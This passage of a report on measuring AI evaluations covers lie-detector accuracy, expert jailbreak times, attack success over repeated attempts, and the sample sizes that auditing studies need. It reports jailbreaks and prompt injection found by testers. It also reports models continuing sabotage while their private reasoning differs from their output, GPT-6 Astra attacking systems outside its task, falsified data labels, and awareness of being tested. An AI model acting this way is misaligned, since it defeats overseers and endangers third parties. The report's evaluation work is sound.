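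A detector with a respectable AUROC can still catch few lies when its threshold is strict. The AUROCs in the next table come from the studies above. The hit rates are calculated from those AUROCs, assuming that scores for lies and truths follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Detector | AUROC | Lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.57 | 2% |
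| Pfründer and colleagues' classifier on courtroom testimony | 0.61 | 3% |
| The same classifier on stories like its training data | 0.86 | 21% |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe on a model with a planted backdoor | 0.993 | 87% |

The threshold also works only if the control data resemble the outputs the probe will score. Suppose the control data are everyday chats, but the target writes code or fiction, and its honest outputs score half a standard deviation higher than the chats. Under the same assumptions, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.4%, or to 9.2% with a shift of one standard deviation. The evaluator would have many more false alarms to deal with, and "a threshold set at 1%" would no longer describe how the probe behaves.

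### Lies the detector has not met

Early results suggested that one lie detector might work in almost all settings. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a black-box method in which a tester asks a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and feeds the answers to a classifier. The classifier, trained only on GPT-3.5 following instructions to lie about facts, also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on lies that arose in settings such as sales.

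Later tests have been less encouraging. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, showed that detectors trained on one type of lie fail on others. This may be because researchers often train detectors on lies that somebody else wrote for the model, so the detectors learn the wrong features. Anthropic therefore tested detectors on lies that open-weight models produced themselves, in 12 settings.

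Detectors of human lies also perform worse on material unlike their training data. Pfründer and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.86 on the kind of story it was trained on, but between 0.55 and 0.61 on four other collections, which included fake reviews and courtroom testimony.

Wen and colleagues found an even larger drop. A probing method that had separated good programs from sabotaged ones almost perfectly in a model with a planted backdoor did little better than chance on their RLHF model. They tried many versions of the probe and reported the best, which should have inflated the result. They concluded that a method that works on planted deception may fail on deception that arises by itself.

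Another explanation is that the RLHF model wasn't lying. It may have believed its wrong answers, or had no belief about whether its programs worked. In that case, a probe would have had no deception to detect, even though the evaluators were misled.

Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* (2026) that this problem affects much of the research. Many model organisms supposedly trained to lie do not clearly believe the opposite of what they say, so a detector's success or failure on them is hard to interpret. The researchers built 13 new model organisms that reason in writing before they answer, and used that reasoning to check what the models believed. They also tested ordinary models instructed to lie.

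*Did you lie?* found that detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were instructed to lie. Every detector that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse when the researchers had trained the model to lie. The paper concludes that existing detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying.

It isn't clear why trained lies are harder to detect. When a model is instructed to lie, the instructions are in its context, and a probe may partly be detecting them. Training also changes a model's activations in ways unrelated to lying, which could make a probe less accurate. A commercial model that had learned to deceive would probably have learned it in training, so a detection rate measured on instructed lies is likely to be too high for such a model. The blue team in the sandbagging game had reason to be cautious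 when its probes pointed to Cedar, although the probes were right.

Competition may produce better detectors. EleutherAI, a research group, took part in a month-long contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to build the best AI lie detector. The teams could compare their scores on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. As with the wizards, the top score is partly luck, so the winner's detection rate should be measured on lies that no team has used to tune its detector.

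Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Anthropic points out that it can only score what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, the detector would flag a shop's chatbot for denying a kettle's known defect, but not for praising the kettle's design without mentioning the defect.

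## Expert testing of released systems

Experts who test a commercial model can't calculate a detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of the model's flaws. Instead, they often report how long it took them to make it fail.

Expert testers usually look for a jailbreak, a way to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which took part in the sandbagging game, also attacks commercial models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. Since every system failed, the useful information is how much effort each jailbreak took.

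### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak in each that covered requests about biological misuse, and the two attacks worked about equally well. The search took ten minutes on the first model and over seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

The expert spent the ten minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new attack. If the first developer had fixed that weakness, the expert might have needed hours to break its model too. The comparison therefore shows that the second model was harder to break when tested, but not that its defences were 40 times better overall.

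Luck also affects how long an attack takes. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed at every moment of work, as in the first section's formula. If two models were equally hard to break and an expert attacked each once, one attack would take at least twice as long as the other two thirds of the time, and at least 42 times as long about 5% of the time. A 40-fold gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the models, but a gap between six hours and seven would not be evidence of one.

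The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the type of request and the developer. UK AISI needed much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other misuse of the same model. Even within one category, models answered some malicious requests with no jailbreak. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some developers' recent systems, while other developers' systems took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Attacks on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were very fast. The seven-hour figure comes from one of the most heavily defended categories, so it is a poor guide to how the same model handles other requests.

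### Six hours for GPT-5.5

OpenAI reported in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI had developed, in six hours of expert work, a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published the following month, also gives a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably referring to the same test.

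The earlier seven hours concerned biology, while the six concerned cybersecurity, where jailbreaks had usually been easier to find. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that defences had stopped improving, and it could even reflect an improvement. It is also unclear whether "six hours" means one expert working for six hours or several people working together for that long. When a reporter visited, four experts were attacking one chatbot, with software sending it thousands of automated prompts, which is a lot more effort per hour than one person typing.

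The figure doesn't describe the released version either, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test. UK AISI could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak that those testers had found and verified. That result covers only known attacks and doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one.

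### Counting computer time instead

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes jailbreak testing by four private organisations. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were based on how much forbidden help an attack obtained and how far it weakened the model's abilities. The card doesn't give the number of hours the testers worked, so readers can't compare the result with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

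OpenAI estimates that part of its own automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 23 years of work by one Nvidia A100 chip. The searches found new jailbreaks that made the model help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. The figure doesn't show how soon the first jailbreak appeared.

OpenAI reported using over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in the earlier GPT-5.6 models. The figure for Astra is lower, but it covers only part of the search and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers do more with the same amount of computing. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less, and neither figure can be converted into expert hours.

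### What affects the time to a first success

The time to a first success depends on the testers as well as the model, and testers improve with practice. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, in an ongoing collaboration not tied to a single launch. OpenAI's private testers have also worked on several of its models, and OpenAI notes that this lets them learn its policies and refine their attacks. If the hours to a first success rise even as testers improve, the defences have probably improved by more than the hours suggest. A fall in hours may mean that the model is weaker or just that the testers are better.

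Testers also reuse earlier attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers used such a technique to jailbreak the next model within minutes, the time recorded for that model would not include the hours spent developing the technique.

Old attacks can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those earlier models to do worse. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers. This is a sensible precaution, but an attacker designed to defeat Astra would be a harder test.

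More access generally makes a jailbreak easier to find. The private testers could see which layer of Astra's safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary users cannot. OpenAI's internal testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer. UK AISI also expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Failure to find a jailbreak is more convincing when testers had extra access, but a quick success is then weaker evidence of how fast ordinary attackers would succeed.

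The rule for when testers stop can distort the times even more. Suppose a jailbreak takes 20 hours on average, with the same chance of success at every moment, and each team gives up after eight hours. About a third of the teams would succeed, and those teams would average less than four hours. If only the successful teams reported their times, a jailbreak would appear to take less than a fifth as long as it does. Teams that run out of time need to report their hours too, as a minimum for how long a jailbreak would have taken.

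### When attack success rates can be compared

A success rate depends on many of the same choices as a time does, though it may look easier to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues require rates to be valid measurements of comparable quantities, and they show how easily a comparison can fail either requirement.

They say researchers should define the quantity by specifying what counts as a success, which harmful goals the test represents, and the attacker's resources and constraints. They compare a careless definition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment but three-year survival for the old one. The new treatment could look better only because its patients had less time to die.

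They found a similar mistake in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, Huang's team collected 392 replies to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they collected and judged only one reply. The gap may be due more to the number of replies than to the attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to Meta's Llama 2, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who had written the requests, reported 31% with one reply per request, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks when each got about 50 tries. The judges and model settings differed, so these numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage could come from having more tries.

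A comparison can mislead even when the number of tries is equal. Some of the requests that Chu and colleagues treated as harmful were not. Of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A high success rate on those requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

The judge can also make more mistakes on one model than another. If a model really gives a harmful reply with probability α, the expected success rate is

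*E*(rate) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it marks as successes. Suppose two models each give harmful replies half the time. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, the measured success rate is 46%. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

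None of this undermines a red team that aims to show a failure is possible, because one working universal jailbreak is enough to show it.

### One attempt, fifteen and a hundred

The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts in the same way that it grows with independent hours of work in the first section.

| Independent attempts | Success rate of 1% per attempt | Success rate of 0.1% per attempt |
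|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 32.4% |

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, a model that never gives a harmful reply would still appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 tries each.

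The average success rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the success rate over many. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 20%. If 20 of them always work and the other 80 never do, the share that works at least once stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. If every request works 20% of the time, that share reaches 89% after ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2. Under most settings they tried, the single-attempt rate stayed around 20%, while the rate over 49 attempts varied a great deal.

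Some system cards now report attack success by number of attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published results from Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from earlier contests to test prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. The card charts the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Within 15, the chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

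If attempts at the same scenario are independent, the 15-attempt figures also set bounds on the rates after 100 attempts. Astra's rate could stay at 8.5%, if a few scenarios always work and the rest never do, or rise to about 45%, if all the scenarios are equally vulnerable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range is 27% to 88%. Astra's rate would probably still be lower, but the ranges overlap, so the 15-attempt figures alone do not guarantee it.

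The same card reports that the defender's average success rate per query on OpenAI's own prompt injection test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. With a failure rate of 0.21% and independent queries, about 3% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries. That is lower than Gray Swan's 8.5%, presumably because the attacks and scenarios were different. The 99.79% and 8.5% figures therefore don't measure the same thing.

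In another OpenAI test, an automated attacker holds a conversation with the model and adapts to its replies. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is closer to what a persistent attacker would face than an average over single attempts, but the result still depends on how strong the automated attacker is.

### Starting sabotage and continuing it

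Tests of whether released models tend to sabotage work raise a similar difficulty, because the result depends on the situation evaluators put the model in. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes two such tests on four Claude models, two of them pre-release versions. The models worked without human help as research assistants inside an AI company.

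In the unprompted test, a model received an ordinary research task and nothing encouraged it to misbehave. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research and whether it threatened the model's own continued operation. In the continuation test, evaluators took a record of another model that had begun to sabotage the research, cut it off partway, and presented it to the tested model as that model's own earlier reasoning and actions. The tested model could then correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

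| Model | Sabotage in the unprompted test | Actively continued the supplied sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 0% |

An evaluator who ran only the unprompted test would have reported no difference between the models. The continuation test suggests that Mythos Preview deserves more concern. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, its private reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In such cases, a model reasons about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless.

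The two results are compatible. The unprompted test is more direct evidence of whether a model would start sabotaging research. A model in real use might never inherit a record like those in the continuation test, but it could in a company where several models share work. UK AISI also thinks a model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, though it does not know how strong that link is.

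The zeros also warrant caution. All four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the evaluators asked them to. In the earlier round of tests described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), some Claude models often refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so a null result with many refusals rests on fewer real tests than the number of scenarios suggests. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, which makes their null results somewhat stronger.

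Google DeepMind built a tool called Gram to look for sabotage by coding and research agents, and reported that its Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026). Many of these cases came from overeagerness, such as getting carried away with a role or pursuing a goal too hard. When the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave, the sabotage rate fell close to zero. The 2% to 3% figure describes the original simulations, and it would be misleading to quote it as Gemini's rate in ordinary use.

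### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Two organisations reached different verdicts on GPT-6 Astra. Both tested whether it would attack something outside its task when a cybersecurity challenge was too difficult.

OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden shortcut near some of the hardest challenges in a public benchmark. Astra never attacked it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI concluded, partly from this test, that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope.

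UK AISI simulated a difficult challenge in which Astra seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 simulations (12%), Astra carried out attacks outside the challenge, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software. It could not reach any real systems. In a later summary, UK AISI said that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. Astra therefore ranked as safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's test, but as more dangerous than earlier models in UK AISI's.

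The difference probably arose because the opportunity to misbehave involved part of the test's own infrastructure in OpenAI's test and the outside world in UK AISI's. The instructions also mattered. When UK AISI made it more explicit that internet access was not allowed, the attacks fell from 60 in 499 simulations to 2 in 500, so a model that is good at obeying stated boundaries can still be poor at inferring unstated ones.

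It is less clear how much UK AISI's result shows about real use. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. The 12% would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated. But even that would not be entirely reassuring, because models from other developers had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking part in earlier security incidents. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

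OpenAI's result of zero failures does not refute UK AISI's finding, because the two tests cover different temptations to misbehave. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in these tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. To find out whether Astra is better or worse overall than its predecessor, the two organisations would need to run both models through both tests and score them the same way.

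A third evaluator, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for only three days, with fast access for two of them. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found no sabotage by Astra in its own unprompted research tests. These results are compatible even if the tasks were equally likely to elicit sabotage, because a behaviour with a rate of 0.17% appears only about once in 590 runs. The instructions mattered here too. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm.

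Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, despite the apparently large improvement from 36% to 0.17%. It cited the short testing period and Astra's awareness of being tested, which the model expressed in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings.

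## How many judgements are needed when detection is near chance

People judging whether a stranger is lying are right about 54% of the time, and auditors in the research sabotage game had an AUROC of 0.59. Scores this close to chance could come from a weak but real ability or from luck. Telling the two apart takes far more judgements than most auditing studies collect.

### Testing one evaluator against a coin

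Suppose an evaluator judges whether each of *n* cases is flawed or sound, and half are flawed. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. The even split matters because, if nine in ten cases were sound, an evaluator could score 90% by calling every case sound. The evaluator's true accuracy, *p*, is the share they would get right over unlimited similar cases.

Observed accuracy varies from one set of cases to the next, and the typical size of that variation is its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For coin flips, this is 0.5/√*n*. In a two-sided 5% test, a result counts as different from chance if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Coin flips produce such a result about 5% of the time.

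Statistical power is the probability that the test detects an ability that is really there, and researchers usually aim for 80%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. So the evaluator's true accuracy has to be 0.84 standard errors above the test's cut-off:

0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√*n* = *p* − 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

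*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

For a true accuracy of 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194.

| True accuracy | Independent judgements for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 54% | 1,224 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the gap between an evaluator's accuracy and 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. An evaluator who spots lies as well as the average person would need to judge more than 1,200 statements before a test could reliably distinguish their accuracy from chance.

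The formula slightly underestimates the number of judgements needed because it treats the count of right answers as a continuous quantity. An exact test on 194 judgements has a power of about 76%, and reaching 80% takes about 204. The error can be larger in more complicated designs. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used a similar formula to plan tests of whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. The recommended sample sizes were wrong in all nine settings that passed the paper's validity checks. Simulating the actual test gave sizes that were large enough, so simulation is the safer way to plan a small study.

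### What five models can show

In the sandbagging game, the blue team classified only one of five models correctly before it had training access. Someone guessing by coin flip would get one or fewer right 19% of the time (6 of 32 equally likely outcomes). So although the team scored worse than chance, the score doesn't show that its ability was worse than chance.

No score on five models can be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Someone guessing by coin flip would get all five right or all five wrong 6.25% of the time, so even the Anthropic researcher's perfect score on five models narrowly misses significance.

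Even with only five verdicts, the blue team's score is evidence against high accuracy on models like those, because an evaluator who was right 80% of the time would get one or fewer right in only 0.7% of games. The evidence is weaker than 0.7% suggests, because one team with one set of expectations made all five judgements. The comparison with a coin is also rough, since the rules set different thresholds for sandbagging and sound models.

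The usual formula for an error bar, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is also unreliable for small samples. For one right answer out of five, it gives an interval from −15% to 55%. For five out of five, it gives an interval of zero width, from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models with known true accuracies and counted how often such intervals contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

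They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 4% to 62% for a score of one out of five, and from 57% to 100% for five out of five. A more cautious, exact method lowers the bottom of the five-out-of-five interval to 48%, so whether that score is distinguishable from 50% chance depends on the method.

### Comparing two kinds of evaluator

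Most questions in this field compare evaluators with each other, for example experts with novices. If one group has accuracy *p*₁ and the other *p*₂, the number of judgements for each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For accuracies of 55% and 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.4875/0.0025, or about 1,530 judgements per group and 3,060 in total. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance (50%) takes only 194 judgements, because the gap is twice as wide and chance accuracy doesn't have to be estimated.

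The research sabotage game had 104 audits. If novices had done half of them and experts the other half, and all the audits had been independent, the game could have reliably detected only a gap between the two groups of about 25 percentage points or more. It is therefore unsurprising that the game did not show whether skill matters.

Whether skill matters more with better tools is harder still to answer. Suppose that without a tool novices are right 55% of the time and experts 60%, and that with it they are right 60% and 70% of the time. The tool has raised the experts' lead from 5 points to 10. To detect that change, a study has to estimate four accuracies, and the uncertainty in all four adds up:

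*n* per group = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.21)/0.05² ≈ 2,940

The four groups need about 11,800 judgements altogether, nearly four times as many as the simple comparison. If the tool changed the experts' lead by 2.5 points instead of 5, the total would rise to about 47,000. A human auditing game is unlikely to be that large, so studies of this question need either much bigger effects or AI auditors, which can repeat the task cheaply.

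The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations. It works out how many test items a comparison needs for 80% power, and can run a simulation when two models tend to succeed on the same items. Official guidance is less detailed. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, mentions power analysis as a way to assess power, but does not cover red-team tests or tests of how models tend to behave.

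### When judgements share a case or an auditor

The figures so far assume independent judgements. The research sabotage game illustrates how much this assumption matters. Its auditors gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so the calculation uses AUROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982) published a standard error for AUROC that medical researchers still use. Their own example had 109 CT scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, which is close to the game's 55 audits of sabotaged records and 49 of honest ones. The formula is

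SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}

Here *A* is the AUROC, *n*₁ is the number of flawed cases and *n*₀ is the number of sound ones. *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random flawed cases both get higher suspicion ratings than one random sound case. *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the probability that one random flawed case gets a higher rating than both of two random sound ones.

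With *A* = 0.588, *Q*₁ is 0.416 and *Q*₂ is 0.435. The numerator is 8.37 and the denominator is 55 × 49 = 2,695, so the standard error is 0.056. The 95% interval is 0.588 ± 0.109, or 0.48 to 0.70. Even on this favourable calculation, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.59. An 80% chance would have required about 160 independent audits of each kind.

But the 104 audits came from only ten projects and 25 people, so they are not independent. If one project's sabotage is unusually well hidden, most people who audit it will miss it. If one auditor is suspicious by nature, all their ratings will be high. The same problem arises in medicine when several lesions come from one patient, and *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley and McNeil formula may then understate the uncertainty.

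Shenoy and colleagues allowed for this by resampling. They drew ten projects from their ten and 25 auditors from their 25, both at random with replacement, then recalculated AUROC for the audits in the draw. They repeated this 4,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.37 to 0.77. When they resampled only the projects, the range was 0.46 to 0.71.

The 104 audits probably carried more information than the roughly 31 independent audits implied by the wider interval. Crossed resampling counts each audit the number of times its project was drawn multiplied by the number of times its auditor was drawn. These products vary about three times as much as the counts in ordinary resampling, so the method would have given an interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.78 even if all 104 audits had been independent. The projects-only interval is probably too narrow, since it ignores repeated auditors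 and comes from only ten projects. The true uncertainty most likely lies between the two, and all of these intervals include 0.5.

Many published error bars do not allow for clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a "95%" interval would contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

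### More auditors or more cases

The organisers of an auditing game can collect more judgements by recruiting auditors for the same cases or by preparing new cases. If every auditor judges a similar number of cases, the variance of the average result is roughly

σ²(cases)/*K* + σ²(auditors)/*J* + σ²(rest)/*N*

where *K* is the number of cases, *J* the number of auditors and *N* the number of audits. The three σ² terms are the variation due to differences between cases, differences between auditors, and everything else. More auditors on the same cases shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged.

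If *m* people judge each case and nobody judges more than one, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many judgements as it would if all were independent. This multiplier is called the design effect, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between cases. A value of 0.2 is plausible. When Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model rewrite stories to fool a lie detector, differences between the original stories accounted for 21.7% of the variation in how far the detector's confidence moved.

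The next table gives the number of cases needed to tell an accuracy of 60% from chance when ρ is 0.2.

| Judgements per case | Cases | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 2 | 117 | 234 |
| 5 | 70 | 350 |
| 10 | 55 | 550 |

With only ten cases, no number of auditors would be enough, because their judgements can never provide more information than 10/0.2 = 50 independent judgements would.

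For example, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested AI models on 36 programming tasks, running each task 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. At 12.4, the 468 runs carried about as much information as 38 independent runs, barely more than the 36 from running each task once.

Organisers still have a strong incentive to add auditors rather than projects, because a new project in the research sabotage game could take the red team up to two weeks, while another audit took 90 minutes of active work. Whether extra auditors are worth adding depends on the claim the study has to support. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Similarly,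 extra auditors are enough to show how well people detect sabotage in those ten projects, but a claim about sabotaged research in general needs more projects, and also more saboteurs, because one person planted all 33 flaws.

### Pairing and mixed-effects models

Organisers can save judgements by testing both kinds of evaluator on the same cases. In a paired design, the analysis takes the difference between the two results on each case, so a case that is hard for everyone does not favour either group. The variance of the difference is

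Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance is positive if both groups tend to succeed on the same cases, and subtracting it makes the comparison more precise. Telling 55% from 60% takes about 1,530 judgements per group without pairing. If results on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, about 765 cases are enough, each judged once under each condition. If the correlation is only 0.2, the study needs about 1,225 cases. Pairing therefore helps less when detection is near chance, because each verdict then depends mostly on noise that the two groups do not share. The follow-up paper *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a similar correction for two AUROCs from the same cases.

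Someone who has already audited a case cannot audit it again with a new tool as if for the first time, so organisers can randomly assign some people to audit each case with the tool and others to audit it without.

Shenoy and colleagues paired their comparison of human and AI auditors by project. Claude Fable 5.1's AUROC was 0.143 higher than the humans', with an interval from −0.035 to 0.326. The interval widened to −0.080 to 0.388 when they also resampled the human auditors, because pairing accounts for differences between projects but not for which 25 people took part.

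A mixed-effects model can handle projects, people and tools together. For a yes-or-no verdict, it might be

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* + *bS* + *cT* + *dST* + *u* + *v*

*P* is the probability that the verdict is correct. *S* is 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice, and *T* is 1 if the evaluator has the tool. The coefficient *d* measures how much more an evaluator's skill matters with the tool, in log-odds rather than percentage points. The term *u* is higher for better auditors, and *v* is higher for easier cases. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. These estimates also help researchers decide whether the next study needs more people or more cases.

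In NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, a set of language models averaged about 83% on two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered repeated table questions more consistently than repeated fallacy questions, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. Repeating questions would therefore add less information for the tables than for the fallacies.

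These models rely on extra assumptions and can't make up for having few projects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple mixed model assumes that results are equally similar within every cluster, even if some clusters are much more uniform than others. It suggests checking the model against a standard error calculated directly from the data. That check is weak with few clusters, because Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors adjusted for clustering also give intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

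### "Not significantly better than chance" and "near chance"

Shenoy and colleagues describe their auditors' AUROC as "not significantly better than chance". This is correct, but it does not show that the auditors were close to guessing, because the interval from 0.37 to 0.77 includes both 0.5, which is chance, and 0.73, which was Fable 5.1's score. A study with few enough cases will fail to find a difference from chance however skilled its evaluators are.

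Showing that evaluators are near chance takes an equivalence test. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest departure from chance they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out accuracy above chance by more than the margin and the other to rule out accuracy below chance by more than the margin. With 5% tests, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies within the margin on either side of chance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models shrunk to save memory, stresses that an equivalence claim has its own sample-size requirement.

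If an evaluator's true accuracy is exactly 50%, showing with 80% power that it lies between 45% and 55% takes

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 857

independent judgements. A margin of 10 points takes about 215, and a margin of 2 points about 5,350. If the true accuracy is 52%, the 5-point margin takes about 1,715, because there is less room between the truth and the upper limit.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, showed performance near chance. He altered the internal computation of eight language models in some trials and left it alone in others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was 0.5007, and an equivalence test showed that it differed from 0.5 by less than 0.0015. As a positive control, a model trained to report such changes answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, so the procedure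 could detect the ability when it was present.

Even this result applies only to what he measured. One of the models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that he could score, so the AUROC of those answers was exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. Likewise, an auditor who always writes "no flaw found" could have useful suspicions that are missing from a yes-or-no verdict.

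| Evaluator | AUROC | Uncertainty | Different from chance? | Within 0.05 of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors | 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.77 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pfründer and colleagues' lie detector, after people rewrote the stories | 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.66 | Yes | Not shown |
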